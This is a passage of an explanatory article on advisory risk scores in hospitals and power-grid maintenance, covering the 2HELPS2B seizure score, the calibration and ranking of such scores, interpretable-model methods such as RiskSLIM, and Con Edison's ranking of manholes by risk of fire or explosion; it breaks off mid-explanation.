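# Advisory risk scores and the people who decide: hospitals, infrastructure maintenance and repair crews

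## What is an advisory risk score, and what is left for the person to decide?

A risk score is a number, computed from known facts about a patient or a piece of equipment, that represents the chance of a bad event such as a seizure or an electrical fire. The score is advisory when a person may follow it, adjust it or set it aside before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use risk scores to choose tests and treatments, and electricity companies use them to choose which equipment to inspect. Some scores are simple enough for a doctor to work out in her head, while others come from software that none of its users can understand.

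The person's part in the decision depends a good deal on the setting. In intensive care, for example, a doctor may have an unresponsive patient whose seizures cause no visible convulsion. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, can reveal such seizures, and the doctor must choose how long to keep it running. A seizure risk score called 2HELPS2B can inform that choice. One point means a risk of about 12% and a recommended 12 hours of monitoring, according to Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. Long recordings are expensive, and where equipment is short they may keep other patients from getting one, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*.

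A maintenance planner at an electricity company has thousands of cases and the budget for only some of them. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) describes ranking algorithms that order New York City's manholes by predicted susceptibility to fires, explosions and smoke, so that the most vulnerable can get priority. The planner decides how far down such a list to spend the budget, and whether to move any case up or down.

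A repair crew needs a route as well as a list of sites ranked by risk. The manhole most at risk may be across the city from the next one on the list, and other sites can fail while the crew is driving. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2011), in *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making*, use failure probabilities and travel times together to compute a route, and assume that nobody can change it once the truck has left.

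| | Doctor | Maintenance planner | Repair crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model shows | One patient's risk, with a suggested length of monitoring | Equipment in order of estimated risk | An order of visits |
| Who decides | The treating doctor | The planner, within a budget | The dispatcher who approves the route |
| Time to decide | Hours | Usually weeks or months | Until the truck leaves |
| What the person may know that is missing from the data | The suspected cause of the illness, or a twitch seen at the bedside | Roadworks due on the same street, or a recent repair not yet on file | A closed road, or a call from a customer at the site |
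| How a mistake comes to light | A later seizure, if anyone sees it | A failure far down the list, perhaps years later | The crew arrives and finds the site sound, or already failed |

The crew, the planner and the doctor find out about their mistakes at different speeds. The crew finds out within the day. *Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information* (2025) includes this in its model, where a crew may have only a probability that a site is faulty until it gets there. The planner finds out slowly because failures are rare, so a year with few failures is weak evidence that the list was good. The doctor may never find out, because a seizure without convulsions can go unnoticed once the electrodes are off.

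### Four degrees of automation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) lists ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. Four degrees are enough for sorting risk scores.

A system may only display a risk. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* describes a planned trial in which software scores a primary care practice's patients every week and shows the 40 with the highest scores to specialists in palliative care, the branch of medicine that relieves the symptoms and distress of serious illness. The specialists read the charts where they need to and judge who should be referred. They can also "snooze" a patient, which rejects the suggestion for 90 days.

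A system can go a step further and recommend an action. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* describes a 2019 trial at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. Clinicians received estimates of their patients' risk of death and prompts to talk with those patients about serious illness, but the conversation still depended on the clinician.

A system can also act unless someone vetoes it. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in a network of cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm picked out patients with advanced cancer, research staff checked the charts, and the clinician got a message. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit. Clinicians let the offer go ahead for 265 of 296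 patients. About 44% of patients in these clinics completed a visit, compared with 8% under usual care, but patients' reported quality of life did not improve.

Finally, a system can act alone. Some electricity companies run software that locates a fault on a power line, isolates it and reroutes power around it. This software responds to a fault that has already happened, so it is not a risk score, but it provides a rare measurement of how much time human approval adds. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) reports that automatic switching takes under a minute and switching with an operator's approval takes five minutes or more. Automatic switching cut the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, and switching with approval cut it by about 35%. Total minutes without power fell by 53%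 and 47%, a much smaller gap. The report leaves out interruptions of five minutes or less, and getting an operator's approval can take that long by itself, which may partly explain the larger gap in customers interrupted. The companies also had different grids, so the comparison is rough. Utilities are still cautious about full automation. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026) describes how the utility DTE is checking the software against real faults, step by step, in a programme that covers 3,300 lines.

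Advisory scores display a risk or recommend an action, and they keep a human in the loop, meaning that no action follows from the model's output until a person has decided. A system that acts alone is not advisory, but one that acts unless a person vetoes it is harder to classify. Clinicians in Tennessee could set the score aside before anything happened, so it was advisory on paper. But the referral process began if they did nothing, so strictly there was no human in the loop. The figure of 265 does not distinguish clinicians who agreed from those who never opened the message. Under the FAA standard, automation for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk should stop short of this and at most suggest a preferred option.

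### Ranking well and stating the right risk

A risk is the probability that a stated event happens within a stated period. A ranking keeps only the order of the risks. A threshold is the risk at which someone acts. Ten invented cases, A to J, show how one of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose one model gives the risks in the upper row, a second model gives double those risks, and the event then happens in cases A and C.

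| Case | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Doubled model | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 36% | 30% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| Event | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes how to calculate it: pair each case that had the event with each case that didn't, and find the share of pairs in which the case with the event has the higher predicted risk. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. A outranks all eight cases without the event, and C outranks seven, all but B. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and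 1 is perfect. Doubling the risks doesn't change their order, so the doubled model's AUC is also 0.94.

Calibration is the match between stated risks and observed frequencies. Of cases given a 20% risk, about one in five should have the event. Two events occurred among the ten cases, where the original model's risks add up to 2.0 expected events and the doubled model's add up to 4.0. Ten cases are enough to illustrate calibration but too few to test it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise curve of stated against observed risk. A fair check also needs a blind test on later events that the model builders had no access to.

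If the doctor acts at 25%, she treats A, B and C when she uses the original model. With the doubled model she also treats D, E and F, none of whom needed it. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example from a comparison of two British models of ten-year heart disease risk, using the records of two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many, because it overstated the risk, even though its AUC was slightly higher.

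The planner with money for three inspections chooses A, B and C with either model. She is harmed only if she uses the percentages themselves, for instance to argue for a larger budget.

For the crew, the answer depends on the kind of error. Tulabandhula and Rudin offer a measure of a route's expected failures that multiplies each site's hourly failure probability by the hours it waits, then adds up the results. Doubling every probability doubles the total for every route, so the best route stays the best. Uneven errors can change which route looks best. Suppose site X is one hour from the depot and site Y is three hours away in the opposite direction, with true hourly risks of 1% and 2%. Visiting X first gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.11 expected failures, and visiting Y first gives 0.01 × 7 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.13. If a model still ranks Y as riskier but puts its risk at 4%, the calculation will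 wrongly favor visiting Y first. Van Calster and colleagues describe a common source of such exaggerated differences, called overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data picks up noise and then gives risks that are too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones.

Even with a well-calibrated model, a person still has to choose the risk threshold for acting. Whether 25% is the right threshold depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a needless intervention, which neither AUC nor calibration measures.

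### Reading the model and departing from it

An interpretable model is one whose workings its users can follow, so they can check how it reached a result. The clearest example is a score made of a few whole-number points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, contrasts interpretable models with two kinds of black-box model: those too complicated for anyone to understand, and those whose owners keep the workings secret. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret and takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a short list of if-then rules, using age, sex and past offences, predicts about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

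Software makers often answer the complaint about black boxes with a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a second method produces afterward. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular method called LIME. It takes a single case, changes the inputs slightly many times, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, which the user then reads. Rudin objects that the simple model cannot agree with the black box everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary, and that even a close copy may rely on different facts. In US data, for example, criminal history and age are correlated with race, so an explanation could cite race and reproduce a black box's predictions quite well even if the black box did not use race.

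This matters most when the person knows something about the case that the model was not given. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, which does not take account of how serious the current crime is. A judge who could see that would know to consider it separately. A readable score also helps prevent double counting. The seizure score already includes a point for earlier seizures, so a doctor who can read it will not raise her estimate again for the same history. With a black box, she would have to guess whether the score already included a fact. Rudin passes rather quickly over one limit of readability. A transparent score shows that a fact is missing but not how many percentage points it should add or subtract, so the person must decide that herself.

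An override is a decision that departs from the score's suggestion. People can override a score without having information it leaves out. When clinicians in the Tennessee trial opted out, the most common reasons were that the patient's symptoms or condition were not severe enough (12 patients), that there was an obstacle particular to the patient (7), and that it was too early (7). The obstacle may well be information the algorithm lacked, but "too early" sounds more like a disagreement with the rule.

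The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FAA standard divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where the user accepts a wrong output without checking it, and errors of omission, where the user fails to notice a problem because the automation gave no warning. A doctor makes an error of commission if she stops the recording because of a low score, despite the twitching she has just seen. A planner makes an error of omission if she never looks at a damaged manhole because it is near the bottom of the list.

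The freedom to override a score is useful only if people use it well. Suppose a score leads to the wrong decision in 10 cases out of 100, and a person overrides it in 12. If seven of her overrides correct an error and five create one, eight wrong decisions remain. If five correct an error and seven create one, there are 12, two more than if she had always followed the score. Sierra-Botero and colleagues say that interpretability should let doctors use their own expertise and decide how far to trust the algorithm. The case for keeping a person in charge of a readable score needs a stronger claim, which evidence can support or refute, that a person who can read the model will decide better than either the model or the person alone.

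## How is an interpretable clinical score built, and what can a doctor check in it?

The seizure score 2HELPS2B has six items, and its name is a mnemonic for them. Five describe patterns on the EEG and one comes from the patient's history. A doctor can add up the points in her head. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) published the score, with the points below, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*.

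| In the name | What the doctor looks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Epileptiform discharges: isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| L | Lateralized patterns: discharges or slow waves that repeat on one side of the brain, or discharges that repeat on both sides independently | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
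| S | An earlier seizure, whether long ago or suspected in the current illness | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges, which may be very short seizures | 2 |

The total can run from 0 to 7. Rudin's slides convert it into a risk of seizure: under 5% for 0 points, then 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1% and 88.1% for 1 to 5 points, and 95.3% for 6 or more. All of these percentages follow from one formula, in which s is the score and e is about 2.718:

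p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

For 2 points, e^(3 − 2) is 2.718, so the risk is 1 / 3.718, or 26.9%. For 3 points, e^0 is 1, so the risk is one half. The odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are e^(s − 3) for a score of s, so each extra point multiplies them by about 2.7. The risk rises less evenly, by about 7 percentage points from a score of 0 to 1 and by 23 from 2 to 3.

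Suppose a patient with bleeding in the brain had rhythmic twitching in one arm yesterday. The twitching counts as a suspected seizure and adds 1 point. The first hour of EEG shows discharges repeating on one side of the brain, which adds another. The score is 2, the odds are 0.37 and the risk is 27%. If those discharges come 2.5 times a second, the patient gets a third point, the odds rise to 0.37 × 2.72 = 1, and the risk is 50%. A doctor who overlooked the twitching in the notes would have calculated 27% instead of 50%, and a colleague could find the mistake in a few seconds.

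A doctor can also check whether the points are sensible. In the 2017 data, patients with an earlier seizure had 2.7 times the odds of another, and one point multiplies the odds by almost exactly that much. Discharges repeating on one side of the brain raised the odds nearly tenfold, yet their item is worth only one point. One reason is that the item also covers patterns that raised the odds only about threefold. The other is that the items for speed and "plus" features apply only to patients who already have a repeating pattern, so those items account for some of the tenfold increase. Multiplying the odds by ten and then adding the points for those items would count the same evidence twice.

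### Checking the table against patients

Struck and colleagues derived the score from 5,427 EEG recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. Each recording lasted at least six hours. To test the score, they split the data into five parts, built a model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The average AUC was 0.819 and the calibration error, the typical gap between stated and observed risk, was 2.7%.

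Reusing one set of records in this way is a weaker test than using new patients. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 other patients at five American centers and one in Brussels. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers considered necessary for clinical use. Several of them had also worked on the original score. The team took its data from existing records and counted any finding missing from those records as absent.

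| Score | Risk from the formula | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | 95.3% | 92% | |

The stated and observed risks match well except at 2 points, where the stated risk is 27% but 34% of patients had seizures in both studies. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error in 2017 ran from 31% to 37%. Changing the formula to fix that row would change the others too, because the same curve produces all of them. In the 2020 patients, the observed risk was also a little above the stated risk at every score from 1 upward. About 22% of those patients had a seizure, compared with about 13% in 2017, so the score held up fairly well in a group where seizures were much more common.

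The 2017 paper reports that 719 recordings, or 12.52% of the total, contained seizures. That percentage fits a total of 5,742 recordings, not 5,427, and the counts for each score also add up to 5,742. The definition of the speed point also changed between 2017 and 2020. The 2017 wording gives the point for any repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz, while the 2020 wording excludes slow rhythmic waves that occur across both sides of the brain, because their speed is not associated with seizures. A doctor using the older wording would give some patients one point too many.

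The 2017 database did not include the length of each recording, so its percentages give the risk of a seizure at any time during monitoring. The 2020 study is more useful on timing because the researchers recalculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, left out patients who had a seizure in that hour, and followed the rest for up to 72 hours. The calibration error was 4.2%. The researchers reported all scores of 2 or more as one group, so it is unclear how well the 50% risk for a score of 3 holds when the score is based on only an hour of EEG.

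From these results they worked out how long to record before the remaining risk of a seizure within the 72 hours falls below 5%.

| Score after one hour | Share of patients | Risk over 72 hours | Recommended recording | Time needed if the doctor accepts only 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 40% | 12.0% | 12 hours | 29 hours |
| 2 or more | 21% | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 30.3 hours |

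The last column shows how much the recording time depends on the risk of missing a seizure that a doctor will accept, and data alone cannot determine what risk is acceptable. For a patient with 1 point, a doctor who will accept a 5% risk can stop after 12 hours, while one who will accept only 2% must continue for more than a day. Struck and colleagues also recommend extending the recording to at least 24 hours if the score rises to 2 or more during the recording. Their schedule does not apply to patients monitored after cardiac arrest to judge their chances of recovery, and it does not cover seizures after the third day.

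If every patient in the table had only the minimum recording, the average would be about 10 hours, less than half of what a flat 24-hour rule would require. According to Rudin's slides, 24 hours of EEG costs $1,600 to $4,000, and the score cut monitoring per patient by 63.6% and saved $6.1 million in one year at two hospitals. The reduction in monitoring is plausible given the schedule, but the slides cite no study for it, and in 2020 the validation team still listed real-world cost-effectiveness as a subject for future research.

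It is less certain that better-targeted monitoring helps patients. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a review, describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG for 30 to 48 hours or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures and related patterns, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months. The reason to use 2HELPS2B is therefore that it finds most seizures with fewer hours of recording, since nobody has shown that it saves lives.

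Hsiao and colleagues later applied the score to routine EEGs in medical intensive care, partly because continuous EEG remains underused. Routine recordings are short, and the 2017 team had warned against relying on the score for recordings of under six hours. They noted that a little over two thirds of EEG abnormalities are evident within the first half hour, so a low score from a short recording is less reliable. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* tests the score against different outcomes, recovery of consciousness and death in hospital. A doctor can read the percentages in the table only as risks of seizure.

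### How a computer chooses the points

Experts have often set such points by hand. A panel chose the items and points of CHADS2, a well-known score for stroke risk, according to Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. For 2HELPS2B, Struck and colleagues used Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, which selects both from data. The result is a sparse linear model: "linear" because it adds up points, and "sparse" because it uses only a few of the available facts. RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimize

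(1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢtᵢ)) + C₀ × k

Here n is the number of recordings, and yᵢ is +1 if recording i contained a seizure and −1 if it didn't. The total tᵢ is the sum of the points plus a constant, which for 2HELPS2B is −3. The number of items is k, and C₀ is the penalty for each one, so an item stays in the score only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

The sum is the logistic loss, which measures how badly the stated risks fit what happened. For a patient with 4 points and a stated risk of 73%, the loss is 0.31 if a seizure occurs and 1.31 if it doesn't. For a patient with 6 points who has no seizure, the loss is 3.05. Overstating or understating risks raises the average loss, so minimizing it tends to produce good calibration as well as good ranking.

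The designers then limit the form the score can take. For 2HELPS2B, they allowed at most six items, with whole-number points between −10 and 10. They can also require the points to agree with medical knowledge, so that an earlier seizure, for example, never lowers the estimated risk.

Restricting a score to whole numbers makes the best one hard to find, because a computer cannot reach it through small, continuous adjustments. RiskSLIM makes the problem easier by approximating the curved loss with flat planes that touch it from below. It then divides the possible scores into groups, discards groups that cannot contain the best one, and adds planes where the approximation is poor. The planes also give a lower limit on the loss of every permitted score. If the best score found so far has a loss equal to that limit, this proves that no permitted score is better.

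Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a shorter score that was quicker to work out. RiskSLIM produced a provably best four-item score, with an AUC of 0.801. A fifth item raised the AUC to 0.816 but took longer to read from the EEG, and the doctors decided that the gain did not justify the extra time. Without proof that the four-item score was the best possible, they could not have known whether a disappointing result came from the four-item limit or from a poor search.

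The traditional shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its weights. Ustun and Rudin tried several versions of it on the seizure data.

| Method | Items | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with no limit on items | 26 | 0.845 | 2.7% |
| Regression with at most four items | 4 | 0.742 | 4.4% |
| The same, rounded to whole numbers | 2 | 0.743 | 7.0% |
| The same, scaled so the largest weight is 5, then rounded | 4 | 0.761 | 12.4% |
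| The same, with every weight set to 1 or −1 | 4 | 0.759 | 24.6% |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |

In these results, most of the fall in AUC comes from cutting the regression down to four items, before any rounding. Rounding the weights hardly affects the ranking but makes calibration worse. With every weight set to 1 or −1, the stated risks are off by about 25 percentage points on average, although the ranking is no worse than before rounding. Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that experts who build scores by hand often adjust them along the way, so real scores may be better than these.

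Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) explain both losses with an example in *FasterRisk*. A common way to get a short regression is to penalize large weights until most of them reach zero, but the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Suppose the remaining weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The most important item now counts the same as each of the next two, and the last three disappear. Under the unrounded weights, a patient with only those last three items has about 2.3 times the baseline odds (e^0.85), but the rounded score gives her the same total as a patient with no risk factors.

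Multiplying the weights by a constant before rounding preserves more detail. Liu and colleagues' method, FasterRisk, searches for a good constant. It first builds a short regression one item at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then looks for models that use different items and fit almost as well. For each model, it tries a range of multipliers, rounding the weights one after another to keep the loss low. It divides by the multiplier when it calculates the risk table, so that larger points do not exaggerate the risk. The process takes minutes on a laptop and produces a pool of scores.

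Liu and colleagues show two scores from one such pool, both for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. Their AUCs on test data are 0.853 and 0.859. One subtracts 2 points if the lesion is oval, while the other doesn't use oval shape and adds a point if the patient is 45 or older. For a woman of 50 with an oval lesion and a clearly defined edge, the score that uses oval shape gives a risk of 6.0% and the other gives 9.7%. The data give little reason to prefer either score, but a radiologist may prefer the one without oval shape, for instance if she knows that her colleagues often disagree about which lesions are oval.

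### Asthma and pneumonia

Experts who can read a model can find faults that no accuracy test would reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients outside the hospital. A neural network, a type of black-box model, gave the most accurate predictions. Another program produced readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

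The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it could have kept asthma patients from getting the care that had protected them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had learned from the same records and they could not tell what similar patterns it contained.

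Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a patient. Doctors can look at each contribution on a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for heart disease and chest pain. Because the contributions are separate, an expert can remove or redraw a misleading one. A test on withheld patients would not have exposed the problem, since those with asthma had received the same intensive care, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma. RiskSLIM's restrictions could forbid a score from subtracting points for asthma, but only if the designers thought of it beforehand.

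The same question applies to 2HELPS2B, because doctors who see an alarming EEG may give antiseizure drugs, which could make patients with the highest scores seem at lower risk than they would be without treatment. In the 2020 study, neither antiseizure drugs nor sedation had a statistically significant association with later seizures, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the table describes patients who were receiving hospital care, so a doctor should not use it to decide that a patient can do without that care.

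The asthma story is one case, and the readers were experts looking for problems. Experiments are needed to find out how often other readers catch such mistakes.

### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Rudin's first argument against black boxes in high-stakes decisions is that an interpretable model can be just as accurate on tabular data. In such data, every column already means something to a person, such as age, number of past strokes, or whether the patient smokes. Her slides describe 2HELPS2B as just as accurate as black-box models, but the published studies do not quite support this, because Struck and colleagues compared it only with forms of regression. The strongest of these used 21 variables and unrounded weights, and had an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B. That is a small loss of accuracy for a score that doctors can calculate without a computer.

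More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build scores from simple threshold rules, such as whether a patient is over 60. Their method adds one rule at a time to reduce the remaining errors, then merges duplicate rules. They compared their scores with XGBoost, a leading black-box method for tabular data, on four yes-or-no prediction tasks. XGBoost had a higher AUC on all four, by 0.003 to 0.025. The comparison favored XGBoost, because they tuned it for each task but left their own method's settings fixed. XGBoost's lead was often much larger on tasks that required predicting a quantity, such as a house price. The new scores also averaged 17 rules on the yes-or-no tasks, which is too many for a doctor to remember.

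Rudin also argues that people can check a readable model for wrong inputs. Staff enter 137 facts by hand for each COMPAS assessment, and Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%, compared with 6% for a score with six items. A mistake in a short score is also much easier to find, although it matters more, since one wrong item in 2HELPS2B changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7.

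She adds that doctors can adjust a readable score for information that the database lacks. They can still get the adjustment wrong. For example, coma earns no points in 2HELPS2B, so a doctor who regards it as a warning sign might add one. Struck and colleagues suggest that coma predicts seizures largely because it accompanies abnormal EEG patterns, which the score already counts, so the extra point might well count those patterns twice.

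The remaining premise is Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may cite facts the black box does not use. Her example is an analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was statistically significant, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and her colleagues doubted that COMPAS was linear. After allowing for age, they could predict its scores about equally well with and without race. This result weakens ProPublica's conclusion, but it does not prove that the secret formula ignores race.

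Rudin concludes from these premises that when an accurate interpretable model is available, there is no good reason to explain a black box instead. This depends on such a model being available, and the usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. She mocks a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. One of her complaints is that the chart seems to assume a fixed dataset and a fixed measure of success. In practice, people who can read a model can find errors in the data, correct them and build a better model, so she expects interpretability to improve accuracy in most cases. The asthma case supports the idea that reading a model leads to corrections. But a corrected model may score worse on the old records, in which asthma patients did die less often, so the benefit can be hard to measure.

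A short list of points doesn't work for images and raw signals, because a single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means nothing by itself. Rudin argues that interpretability is a matter of degree and takes different forms for different data. With Chen and Bei, she developed concept whitening, which rearranges one layer of a neural network so that each direction in it corresponds to a concept chosen by people, such as "airplane" or "bed". Users can then follow how strongly an image matches each concept as it passes through the network. She reports no loss of accuracy, though the designers must supply example images for every concept. The method is useful for finding faults, but the network is still much less interpretable than 2HELPS2B, because nobody could work out its answer by hand.

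An EEG is a raw signal, so a person interprets it before the 2HELPS2B score is calculated. In the 2017 study, everyone who entered patient data had to complete training on the EEG patterns and pass an exam. Any doctor can check the addition and whether the patient had an earlier seizure, but checking the other five items requires reading the EEG. A doctor who can't do that has to trust someone who can.

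## How did New York's power company use a ranked list of manholes?

Con Edison supplies New York City with electricity through the oldest and largest underground electrical system in the world. In the late 1990s the company began to suspect that its own records, some of which go back to the 1880s, could help it predict failures. In 2004 it started inspecting manholes before anything went wrong in them and began working with Columbia University to test the idea. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable clinical scores, led the manhole research, first at Columbia and later at MIT, according to Science News. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the methods for the whole grid. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) concentrates on manholes and on what Con Edison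 did with the results.

Manholes give workers access to the low-voltage cables that run under every street and carry power into buildings. The insulation on these cables breaks down over months or years and can catch fire. Smoke or flames then come up through the manhole, and the fire can spread along the ducts to the next manhole. If the cover is solid, gas collects beneath it, and a spark can set off an explosion strong enough to throw the cover into the air.

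Con Edison can't prevent this by replacing all its cables. The city has about 94,000 miles of underground cable. In 2011 the company spent $1.2 billion on upgrades and replaced 1,550 miles of it. At that pace, replacing all of it would take about 60 years. Age alone doesn't show which cables to replace first. At least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables date from before 1930, and many of them still work reliably. Rudin and her colleagues found that age was not the most important predictor of failure. Monitoring devices on every cable would cost too much, and they might mainly detect failures that had already begun. That leaves inspection, and with tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan alone, the company has to decide which to inspect first.

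### Turning dispatchers' notes into data

The fullest record of past trouble was a collection of more than 150,000 "trouble tickets", the notes that dispatchers type while they direct a repair. One ticket describes a smoking manhole and a smell of burning wires. The crew found light smoke, cleared out the burned pieces of cable and reported that the remaining cables needed rearranging along the walls, but the ticket doesn't show whether anyone did that. Several dispatchers may add to one ticket, each using their own shorthand, and the researchers found at least 38 ways of writing "service box", a type of manhole.

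At first the Columbia team couldn't read the tickets and didn't trust them. Steve Ierome, an experienced Con Edison engineer, thought they were valuable. Under his "hotspot" theory, a manhole that has had even minor trouble, such as flickering lights, is more likely to have a fire or explosion later. The theory makes physical sense because failing insulation causes both minor and serious events. Using minor events also gives a model more examples to learn from, since serious events are rare. Past events did turn out to be among the strongest predictors, and Rudin and colleagues found that including minor events made a model better at predicting serious ones.

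Before using a ticket, the team had to work out where the event happened. Dispatchers misspelled street names and mistyped manhole numbers, and two manholes could share a number. The team therefore located each event twice, once from the street address and once from the manhole number in the text, and kept the match only if the two locations were within 200 meters of each other.

The team also had to decide which events were serious. At first, the researchers relied on the code each ticket carries for the type of trouble, such as a manhole fire. But when Con Edison's engineers read a sample of tickets and labeled them by hand, their labels often differed from the codes. The engineers' labels made up for the lack of a working definition of a serious event, according to *Reducing noise in labels and features for a real world dataset* (Passonneau, Rudin and colleagues, 2009). The team then used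 the labels to train a computer program to sort the other tickets into serious events, possible precursors and non-events, and ignored the non-events. The program uses a ticket's words, length and coded fields, with about 5,000 to 7,000 variables for Manhattan and 9,000 to 15,000 for Brooklyn.

Finally, the researchers had to connect cables to manholes, because the cable records came from the accounting department and the manhole locations from elsewhere. Matching the identifiers directly worked for only about half of the cable records. The team corrected spellings, searched neighboring blocks, and, if it knew only one end of a cable, chose the nearest plausible manhole for the other. This raised the share of records matched to about three quarters. About 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, which helped the team find the remaining errors.

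### Learning to rank

Accuracy, the share of cases a predictive model gets right, is a poor measure for rare events, though it is the usual one. In the Bronx, 18 of 27,212 manholes had a serious event in 2009. A model that predicted no events would have been right for 99.93% of manholes but would not have helped anyone choose which ones to inspect.

The researchers instead used learning to rank, a family of methods that search engines use to order web pages. Their model scores each manhole with a weighted sum of about 106 variables, such as the number of serious events that started in the manhole, the number of main cables, and whether the cover has vents. To choose the weights, a computer compares two to three million pairs of manholes. In each pair, one manhole had a serious event in the following year and the other didn't. A pair is misranked if the manhole without the event has the higher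 score. Reducing the number of misranked pairs raises the AUC.

The AUC gives equal weight to mistakes at the top and bottom of the list, but a planner with a small budget cares mostly about the top. Suppose two models rank the same six manholes differently, and two of those manholes will have an event.

| Position on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | event | no | no | no | no | event |
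| Model 2 | no | no | event | event | no | no |

Each model misranks four of the eight pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.5. But a planner who can inspect only two manholes will reach one of the dangerous ones with model 1 and neither with model 2.

Rudin's method, the P-Norm Push, is designed to tell these lists apart. For each manhole without an event, count how many manholes with an event are below it, raise that number to a power p, and add up the results. In model 1, each of the four manholes without an event has one event below it, so the total is 4 whatever the power. In model 2, the first two manholes have two events below them and the last two have none. With p = 1 the total is again 4, but with p = 4 it is 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 32. A computer that minimizes this total will therefore prefer model 1. The actual method replaces the count with a smooth quantity that is easier to minimize:

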